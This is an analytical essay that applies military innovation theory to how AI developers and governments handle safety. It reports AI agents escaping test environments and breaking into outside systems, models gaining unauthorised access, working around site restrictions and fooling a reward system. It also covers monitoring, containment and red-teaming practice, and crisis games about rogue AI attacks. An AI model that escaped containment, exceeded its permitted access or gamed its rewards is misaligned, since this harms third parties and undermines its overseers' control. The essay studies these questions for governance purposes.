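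The Battle of Cambrai shows that the tank's apparent value depended on how the army measured it. On 20 November 1917 nearly 400 fighting tanks led an advance of about four miles in a day, and ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and took back much of the ground. The battle achieved little in ground held at the end, but staff officers who compared the manpower it used with that of earlier offensives could see that tanks had saved a great many soldiers. According to Rosen, the tank's value became clear only when the army began to make this comparison. Even then, the army had no central organisation for spreading tank tactics, though J. F. C. Fuller of the Tank Corps staff was pressing it to create one. The war ended 26 months after the tank's first battle.

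Rosen may put too much weight on measurement here. The tanks of 1916 were few and unreliable, and a general with perfect figures might still have decided to wait for better tanks. The British army also learned a good deal in those years. Historians call this its "learning curve", and RUSI's *Beyond the 'Learning Curve'* accepts that it explains how the army won one engagement after another by 1918, but not the larger changes in how armies fought long campaigns. This fits Rosen's distinction between reform and innovation, since gunners and infantry already knew what a good barrage should do, but the army still had to find out what tanks were for.

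The American cases support Rosen more strongly. Bomber commanders judged their progress by how many enemy fighters their gunners claimed to have shot down. The submarine force counted the ships and tonnage it sank, and in Rosen's view the Navy was slow to ask how the losses were affecting Japan's economy, which depended on imported oil. According to Hoffman, Japan lost 15 tankers in the last four months of 1943, more than in the previous two years. Concentrating on tankers earlier might have shortened the war, although many of the torpedoes fired at them before the autumn of 1943 would also have failed.

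The war in Ukraine has reopened the argument, as in *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), subtitled "Was Rosen Wrong?". In 2024, during a full-scale war, Ukraine made its drone forces a separate branch, which is innovation by Rosen's definition. But drone crews film most of their strikes, so Ukrainian commanders can see within minutes what a drone has hit and roughly what it cost. British generals in 1917 had nothing comparable. Rosen's theory implies that wartime innovation should be faster where results are this easy to measure, and perhaps only there.

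### Which cases scholars study

Rosen left bad innovations out of his book, explaining that he had searched extensively and found no clear case in the US military, and that its mistakes seemed to be failures to innovate. Kuo objects that nearly all theories of military innovation rest on cases that improved performance. Adam Grissom had already noticed in 2006 that scholars seldom counted a change as an innovation unless it made a force more effective.

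The number of bad American innovations depends partly on how events are labeled. Rosen could describe unescorted bombing as a failure to develop an escort fighter, while Kuo could call it a gamble on the bomber. Both descriptions fit the events, but under the first the number stays at zero.

Rosen's successful cases can show that promotion pathways help new ways of war survive, but not that the pathways select good ones. Bomber advocates had a promotion pathway too. By the late 1930s they held many of the Air Corps's most influential posts, and Claire Chennault, the leading advocate of fighters at its tactical school, retired in 1937. Officers who have built their careers on an idea will have trouble noticing that it is wrong, and they will be in charge when war comes.

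The evidence that war corrects mistakes has a similar bias, because it comes mostly from countries that lasted long enough to correct them. The United States had an ocean on either side, strong allies and the largest industry in the world, so it could survive 21 months of bad torpedoes. The French army also adapted in 1940. By early June its divisions on the Somme were defending in depth, around strongpoints that could hold out after tanks had passed them, and they fought noticeably better than the armies on the Meuse had in May. But France had already lost many of its best divisions, and on 17 June its government announced it was seeking an armistice.

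## What Posen's account implies for AI: pressure from outside

The French army learned to defend in depth a few weeks too late. In Posen's theory, worried politicians prevent such delays by forcing an armed service to change before the war. The equivalent for AI would be governments pressing frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) to strengthen their safeguards before a disaster.

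### Who plays which part

Scholars who apply military innovation studies to AI have mostly written about how armed forces adopt it. Daniels does this through the case of naval aviation, and Johansen and Kruck look at government contractors. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, comes closer to safety by comparing the feedback that restrains companies with the feedback that restrains armed forces, but does not draw on Posen. None of these works applies Posen's theory to AI developers, so the parallel is an inference, and it fits some of the roles in his theory better than others.

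Like a military service, an AI developer wants to grow, dislikes inspection, knows far more about its work than its overseers do, and keeps much of that work secret. Customers give it plenty of feedback on its products by complaining or leaving, but that feedback can't show whether its safeguards would hold against a much more capable model. Government agencies that use AI, such as the Pentagon, are even closer to Posen's original subject.

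For AI companies, legislators, regulators and attorneys general take the place of Posen's ministers, but they have less power. A defence minister controls the army's budget and approves its generals. No American official sets an AI company's budget or appoints its chief executive, so governments have to rely on laws, subpoenas, fines and lawsuits.

Whistleblowers and dissenting researchers are the closest equivalent in AI to Posen's mavericks. They should probably be less afraid to dissent than officers are, because a researcher who leaves one company can usually join another.

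Organisation theory predicts that a military service left alone will change mainly after a failure, or when it sees a chance to expand. Safeguards use computing power, slow research and seldom bring in much new business, so the theory implies that AI developers left alone will strengthen them mainly after existing ones have failed. It would count against this prediction if a developer gave up substantial computing power or research time to strengthen its safeguards before any failure and without outside pressure.

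### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face got in touch.

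OpenAI then made expensive changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Before July it had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every test in which a model could use tools. It then extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for its more capable models. After one of the most serious alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is false, or they must pause the activity that set it off.

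EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that in September the new monitoring caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's new containment rules. It now trains research models without live internet access, has teams of its own models try to break out, and can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

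Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also changed its practice after failures, some of them its own. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records, and on 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad.

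Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder behaviour. Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal but still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. That is a strong response to a small failure, since some tests are less realistic without the internet.

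So far this is what Posen's theory predicts, but some evidence from 2026 points against it. In February Anthropic threw away three days of training on a new model because the model had learned to fool the reward system. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work that spring. At that point nobody outside the company had complained, and Anthropic did not yet know about the January incident.

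These steps are evidence that a developer can act on warning signs before anyone outside is harmed. The evidence is weakened by its source, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company published a month after disclosing the incidents, when it had good reason to show it had been careful. Anthropic also acknowledges that the spring work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the failures occurred.

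OpenAI also attributed its August pause to both the attack and preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development at that level, whether or not the company planned to release the model. Coulton (2025), published by OpenAI in December, reported that the company was planning as though each new model could pose a "high" risk. A capability measurement might therefore have led to a pause without any attack, but the two came within weeks of each other, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have.

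The record suggests a weaker version of the prediction. Developers sometimes fix their training methods when they notice something wrong, but they left gaps in containment and monitoring until a model had reached somebody else's computers. This evidence covers one year and two companies, and the companies wrote most of the accounts themselves.

### Laws that came first

AI developers faced some pressure from governments in 2026. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in 2025, a year after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Its governor signed that law in July 2026,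 the month of the Hugging Face attack, but the attack probably did not prompt it, since a bill takes months to draft and pass.

In all four cases legislators acted on forecasts of harm, much as Posen's ministers rearm on a forecast of war. The content of the laws is less encouraging for his theory, because most of the early obligations concern documents. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices match the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. According to the governance framework, its processes apply to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later were running on experimental models under test.

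This resembles the US Army's answer to Kennedy, which was mostly changes that a committee could easily see. But the comparison is a little unfair to the legislators, because the stronger parts of the laws had not yet taken effect. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and the audits are more than a year away. Nobody can judge these laws properly until regulators have used them.

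After the attack, officials moved faster. By early October, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bonta sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had put growth ahead of safety and lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than on SB 53. This is probably in part because SB 53 is aimed mainly at incidents that kill or injure people or that point to a risk of catastrophe, while the attack on Hugging Face was a break-in.

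### Rivals and speed

The most serious weakness in the analogy with Posen is that the danger comes from a different source. His politicians fear another state, so they make the army better at fighting it, and the country becomes safer from that state. An AI developer's rival is another developer, but much of the danger comes from the systems the developer itself builds. Fear of the rival can therefore lead a company to move faster and check its systems less.

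Monitoring uses computing power, which puts a developer under pressure when its competitors don't monitor. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. At that rate, a developer that monitors everything can do about 83 percent as much work with the same computing power as a competitor that monitors nothing. If both monitor, neither falls behind. The real gap is smaller because monitoring covers only part of a company's computing, but pauses add to it.

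*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (an analysis in AI Today, 2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI held back twice, so rivalry doesn't rule out caution, but its rivals did not have to follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that just before the August announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a general slowdown unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

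The same problem is starker in military agencies. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Sullivan quotes, treats slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It also orders a review of the funding for exercises that make too little use of AI. Sullivan argues that competition, secrecy and the ability to shift the consequences of mistakes onto taxpayers and foreign civilians all weaken the feedback that would slow a private firm. The strategy is civilian intervention of the kind Posen describes, in which political leaders who fear a rival override a cautious organisation, and here it produces haste.

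More outside pressure will therefore make AI safer only if the people applying it fear accidents at least as much as they fear falling behind. A government that worries mainly about China may push its developers to take more risks, and one that worries about both China and accidents may give them contradictory instructions.

Rivalry may also explain why developers have been asking for regulation, when Posen would expect them to resist it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, but did not specify who should enforce this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to make developers secure their systems. Anthropic wants a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace. When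 a rule binds everyone, developers no longer lose ground to rivals by being careful. Asking for regulation also gives the companies a chance to write the rule, as Army officers once drafted the memo on helicopters that McNamara signed.

### Whether outsiders know enough

Posen's ministers cannot write doctrine, and few legislators could design a secure environment for testing AI models. Critics of regulation conclude that overseers will either accept whatever the companies tell them or impose rules that do no good. Company secrecy makes oversight harder. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI now lets employees flag incidents for publication, but its Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement.

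In Posen's account, a maverick supplies the knowledge that the minister lacks. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard it can be to supply that knowledge. The company accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI denies that the firings concerned safety or speaking out (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, although OpenAI had made him its technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack.

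Too little is public to say whether the three were mavericks in Posen's sense, but their position shows a gap in the law. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy lawyer Charlie Bullock, who explains that California protects employees who raise concerns with the government or inside the company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thinks this distinction is probably right. The law encourages the alliance between dissenters and officials that Posen describes, but many of the outsiders who could understand a dissenter's evidence work at nonprofits such as METR.

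Overseers may need less expertise than the critics suppose. Anthropic's four incidents began with an internet connection that somebody had left open. A regulator who knew nothing about machine learning could have asked whether anyone had checked the connection, and Anthropic now tells its partners to check before every evaluation. Similarly, a congressman who knew nothing about exploders could have asked how many live Mark 14 torpedoes the Navy had fired.

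The Hugging Face attack was a harder case, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about. Finding such flaws takes skilled people who are trying to break the system, and a government would have to hire them or require companies to do so. The Illinois audits are an attempt to buy this expertise, although the auditors will depend on the developers for access. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, six days to investigate the attack, which critics thought was too short.

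### Risks already seen and risks not yet seen

The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI can advance faster than researchers can gather evidence about its dangers. Governments that act early may adopt rules that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent harm.

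For some risks, the dilemma has largely disappeared. We now know that AI agents can escape from test environments, break into other organisations' systems and work around restrictions, and that their developers may not notice for months. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has disclosed similar incidents, so the problem extends beyond two companies. Governments can treat these failures much as they treat industrial accidents, by finding the causes and requiring repairs.

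The dilemma remains for disasters that nobody has seen, such as an irreversible loss of control over AI or an AI-assisted attack that kills thousands. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low", though not negligible, risk that the models Anthropic had then deployed would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. The incidents of 2026 don't refute this, because none came close to a catastrophe and some involved newer models. But they weaken the assumption that developers would quickly notice a model acting outside its limits, which was one reason for optimism.

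The fixes made after July may also be too specific to July's failures. Anthropic attributes its incidents partly to recklessness, meaning that Claude was willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. A model that deliberately hid its aims would be harder to catch than a reckless one, which leaves traces. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on reading a model's reasoning, which the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits is not always an accurate picture of its motives. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that most of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is now rewriting, dates from 2023, when many of its risks were still theoretical. A new version based on the attack could become outdated just as quickly.

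Legislators can reduce the dilemma by starting with measures that produce evidence and impose little burden if the danger proves small, such as incident reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. A compulsory pause is much more burdensome and harder to justify on a forecast. But incident reports cover only what has already gone wrong. Officials have to rely on tests and predictions to assess disasters that haven't happened, and most of the people who can produce these tests and predictions work for the developers.

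## What Rosen's account implies for AI: leaders, careers and exercises

Rosen's theory implies that the careers of the people who do this testing matter. If he is right, outside pressure will achieve little unless senior people at the developers already expect a new kind of danger, give staff daily work that prepares for it, and promote those who do it well. Rosen, like Posen, wrote about armed forces, so applying his theory to AI companies is an inference.

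### An agreed picture of the danger

Rosen's sequence begins with a lasting change in a service's circumstances, which for AI developers is the steady growth in what their models can do. Senior people then need a theory of victory. For AI safety, this would be an agreed account of how a dangerous capability would first appear and what the company would do about it.

Anthropic wrote down such a picture in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stricter safeguards at each. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

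The danger was hard to recognise. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy, it explained that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such studies finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

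The interwar US Navy had an easier task than AI developers do. Daniels notes that American strategists had identified Japan as their main Pacific rival as early as 1905, which gave the Navy a definite enemy and ocean to plan for. AI developers have to picture several unrelated dangers, including biological weapons, hacking and loss of control over a model, and a company can picture one well and another poorly.

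It is also unclear whether the planned response would work. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. This uncertainty isn't a reason to delay the later steps, though. The US Navy started building careers for aviators about twenty years before it had a full theory of what carriers could do.

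### The new work and who does it

In AI safety, the equivalents of the naval aviators' scouting and gunnery spotting are evaluation (measuring whether a model can do something dangerous), red-teaming (trying to get past its safeguards) and incident response (stopping a failure and finding its cause). The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the AI Security Institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to a custom algorithm. Sweeney wants Air Force engineers to red-team the operators as well, by looking for ways squadrons misuse AI tools.

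Britain has made this work a respectable career quite quickly. The AI Security Institute dates from November 2023 and lists more than 100 technical staff and leaders who previously worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the intelligence agency GCHQ. Most of its job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, plus a generous pension. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) acknowledges that private companies pay more, but says the institute has still attracted top technical people and found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

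The work can also lead to senior government posts. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before becoming the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2026 she also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

But nobody at the institute can stop a training run. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, and they think its access to models has been under threat. In Rosen's terms, the institute offers careers in advising rather than command, much as the Army does for its new robotics technicians. The institute's American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was also set up to work through voluntary agreements.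 Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025 and later joined Anthropic.

The people who decide on training and release work for the developers. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its scaling policy. Sam McCandlish held it first, and Jared Kaplan took over in 2024. Both were co-founders best known for research on how models improve as they grow, so they had authority but had not risen by testing models for danger. They most resemble the captains who took Moffett's observers' course late in their careers. Such an appointment can work well, but a young evaluator can't tell from it whether testing models leads to promotion.

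Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. In 2024 OpenAI also put Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, in charge of a board committee that can delay releases.

OpenAI's record on careers is less encouraging. In July 2023 it formed a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ten months later both team leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike complained publicly that products had taken priority over safety, and moved to Anthropic. After seeing this and the three dismissals of autumn 2026, an ambitious researcher might well choose a different speciality.

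A few well-known departures are weak evidence, however, because they don't show how many safety staff a company has quietly promoted. By Rosen's reasoning, it would be more useful to know how many of the people who approve training runs have spent several years on evaluation, red-teaming or incident response, and how often objections from such people have delayed a run. Developers could publish both figures without giving away technical secrets.

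### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Exercises let people practise this work before a disaster. RAND, an American research organisation, expects US policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) to develop mainly through crises, because its effects are too uncertain for governments to deal with in advance. So its researchers run short crisis games for officials and analysts.

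*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a game called Robot Insurgency, held from spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and needed no preparation. In each, 11 to 14 people played the president's senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts.

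In the first turn, the players learn that a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, they learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

The players' advice depended almost entirely on whom they blamed for the attack. If it was China, they wanted to prepare for a move against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks immediately. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so they looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They also wanted to shut down only the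 most dangerous machines, but weren't sure the government knew which ones those were or could coordinate with the companies that owned them. They concluded that the United States had no adequate plan for responding to such an attack and had not built the means to carry out a response.

Like the Newport games, these findings are useful because they expose problems nobody had dealt with. They are much weaker evidence about which response would succeed, because the designers wrote both turns in advance, so no opponent was free to surprise the players, and the results are the observers' summaries of a discussion. The scenario's first question was a good one, though. In the much smaller attack on Hugging Face about a year later, even the developer didn't know at first what its own agents were doing.

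RAND has run hundreds of such games, according to its *"Day After" AGI Games*. Girven, writing for the project, earlier counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year. In a scenario called Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion drive to build AGI within a year while an American company claims it already has it and asks Washington for help. Six groups of players found they needed a reliable way to check such a claim. In another *Infinite Potential* report, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) cover a biological scenario and recommend closer monitoring for outbreaks and for the spread of dangerous capabilities.

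A two-hour game is very short compared with the 11 months that naval officers spent at Newport, and those officers went on to command the ships. By Rosen's reasoning, RAND's games will matter more if the same officials play repeatedly and later hold the posts they rehearsed. The Robot Insurgency players were officials and analysts, so none of them ran an AI company, although they expected to need the companies' experts.

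Another game, Intelligence Rising, partly fills that gap. It began in 2018 as a loose scenario exercise and became a more structured tabletop game in 2019. Players act as states such as the United States and China and as developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build transformative AI. In several years of play, races between them tended to be destabilizing, and good outcomes usually depended on cooperation between rivals. The game is better than RAND's at showing why a company might ignore its own safety staff, but its rules reflect what the designers already believe about AI races, so its results can't be used to confirm those beliefs.

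Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, argues that games help only when organisers repeat them often, learn from each one and pass the lessons into doctrine. It wants Congress to fund a permanent crisis-simulation centre in the Pentagon. RAND has already run its games repeatedly. It matters more whether anyone in government writes the response plan that RAND's players found missing, and whether later players can make that plan fail.

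### Developing several safeguards

Rosen advised building several prototypes of a weapon and delaying mass purchases. This advice also seems to apply to safeguards, because a developer doesn't know which ones will work on models it has not yet trained. Suppose each of three safeguards has a one-in-three chance of preventing a certain failure, independently of the others. Building one gives the developer a 33 percent chance of being protected, while building all three gives it about a 70 percent chance.

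In practice, the safeguards may fail together. A model that had learned to hide its aims might defeat both a monitor that reads its reasoning and a test of its behaviour. This favours combining safeguards that depend on different assumptions, such as one that watches the model and one that physically limits what it can reach.

Anthropic's filters for dangerous biological requests are a good example of early development. The company built them to meet its own standard, switched them on in May 2025, and found the cost reasonable. Sweeney sensibly suggests trying new tools first where mistakes would do little harm. A new fuel-planning program, for example, should not be used for the first time on a flight across an ocean.

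But Rosen's advice to delay assumes that a service can expand production quickly later. An AI developer can do that with a software filter, but not with protection for a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against the best-equipped state hackers. Anthropic cites a RAND estimate that such protection is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. A developer that waits until it needs this protection will be too late. Anthropic's published goals include "moonshot" research projects on information security, which are a reasonable start.

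### Promotion times and AI forecasts

Rosen's mechanism is slow. The aviators who were already flying in 1921 could expect to become admirals 23 to 27 years later, while captains who took Moffett's course were three to seven years from that rank. The table applies those figures to AI safety, but this is a rough inference from one navy, and AI companies may promote people much faster.

| Way to get experienced people into deciding posts | Time needed | Result if it starts at the end of 2026 |
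|---|---|---|
| Promote a new generation from junior posts | 23–27 years | 2049–53 |
| Retrain people who are already senior | 3–7 years | 2029–33 |
| Hire from outside or reorganise | Under a year | 2027 |

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If these dates are right, only hiring and reorganisation would be fast enough.

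Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May, the institute asked its panel about affordable AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such AI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 2047. If the panel is right, a generation that starts safety work now would reach senior positions about when it was needed.

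Some of the gap arises because the two groups forecast different milestones. Replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming professionals in every office occupation, and the panel's milestone also depended on cost and on the panel's own agreement. But the AI Futures Project also forecast AI that beats top experts at almost everything, which is at least as demanding as the panel's milestone, so the two groups do disagree.

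Recent evidence favours the earlier dates. The panel's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed, METR, which measures this, reported a model that could manage tasks of 3.1 hours. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it more, while the heads of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic.

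The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a good deal, however. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his estimate from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November revision rests largely on METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A planner should therefore take 2027 seriously without treating it as settled. Even a one-in-four chance of the early dates would make waiting for a new generation a poor plan.

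### Hiring from outside

AI companies can change their staff faster than the Navy could. The Navy had to promote its admirals from within, while a company can hire a chief scientist this month and rearrange its teams the next. Anthropic was founded only in 2021, so nobody has had a 25-year career there, and it moved many engineers to security work in a single spring. The AI Security Institute assembled its technical staff within about two years. Much of Rosen's timetable therefore doesn't apply to developers, which weakens any argument that they must start now or be too late.

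Speed also makes changes easier to reverse. A chief executive who can create a safety team quickly can also close it quickly, as OpenAI did with Superalignment. The Navy's slow promotions were a nuisance in the 1920s, but by the 1940s aviators held too many senior posts for a new chief to remove them.

Hiring also mostly moves experienced people between organisations. Leung went from OpenAI to the British government, Kelly from the American government to Anthropic, and Leike from OpenAI to Anthropic. Each move may have helped the new employer, but the supply of people who can evaluate a dangerous model grows only when somebody trains new ones. A developer in a hurry can retrain its own senior engineers, much as Moffett did with captains, which is probably the part of Rosen's account that developers can use most quickly.

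### The pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew

Rosen expects changes led by insiders to last because insiders stay longer than ministers. Anthropic's pause commitment does not fit that view easily. Its leaders made the commitment themselves in September 2023 and withdrew it on 24 February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy, before the company had reached the higher levels at which the commitment would have constrained it most.

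Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In its own explanation, Anthropic also said that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but thought this would defeat the purpose.

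Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company has replaced some hard commitments with public, nonbinding safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also publishes reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. An appendix to the policy contains commitments related to competitors. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by 26 May.

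Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard all such promises by developers as worthless. The second view goes too far. The company kept its filters against biological misuse and continued to improve them, and later in 2026 it cut off live web access for its internal tests, though no pledge required it to. Anthropic kept the parts of the policy that already had staff, tools and daily work attached to them, and dropped a promise about an event that had not happened yet.

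This pattern fits Rosen's emphasis on daily tasks, but it also supports Posen's argument. The insiders could have kept their promise but gave it up, partly because their rivals had no similar obligation. Only Congress could repeal the 1926 rule on carrier commands, but nobody outside Anthropic had comparable power over its policy. A developer's own staff may be best placed to design a safeguard, but an outside rule is probably needed to keep it when it becomes expensive.

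### What a slower pace would buy

Lifland and colleagues want developers to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is also seeking a G-20 deal on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times.

Suppose AI that can replace the best researchers is one year away at the current pace. If METR's estimate is right, returning to the historical pace would make it about two years away. Cutting the current pace to a third would make it three, just enough time for the fastest of the retrained senior staff in the table. Waiting for a new generation would require cutting the pace to about a twenty-fifth, which no plausible agreement would do. These figures are an inference and ignore the acceleration that AI itself is causing, so a slowdown that started early might gain more time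 than they suggest.

A slower pace would also give research time to catch up. A laboratory trial on biological risk would be more useful if it finished while the model it studied was still the strongest available. Security projects that take years could make more progress, and governments could write a response plan and then test it in a game.

But extra time wouldn't ensure that anyone used it well. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance started work on the Mark 14 torpedo's magnetic exploder nineteen years before going to war with it, yet never fired a production Mark 14 at a real target before the war. A slowdown also wouldn't provide evidence from a real disaster. Lifland and colleagues add that China could probably steal the method for training a highly capable model, and perhaps the model itself, so even an agreement among American companies might gain less time than planned.
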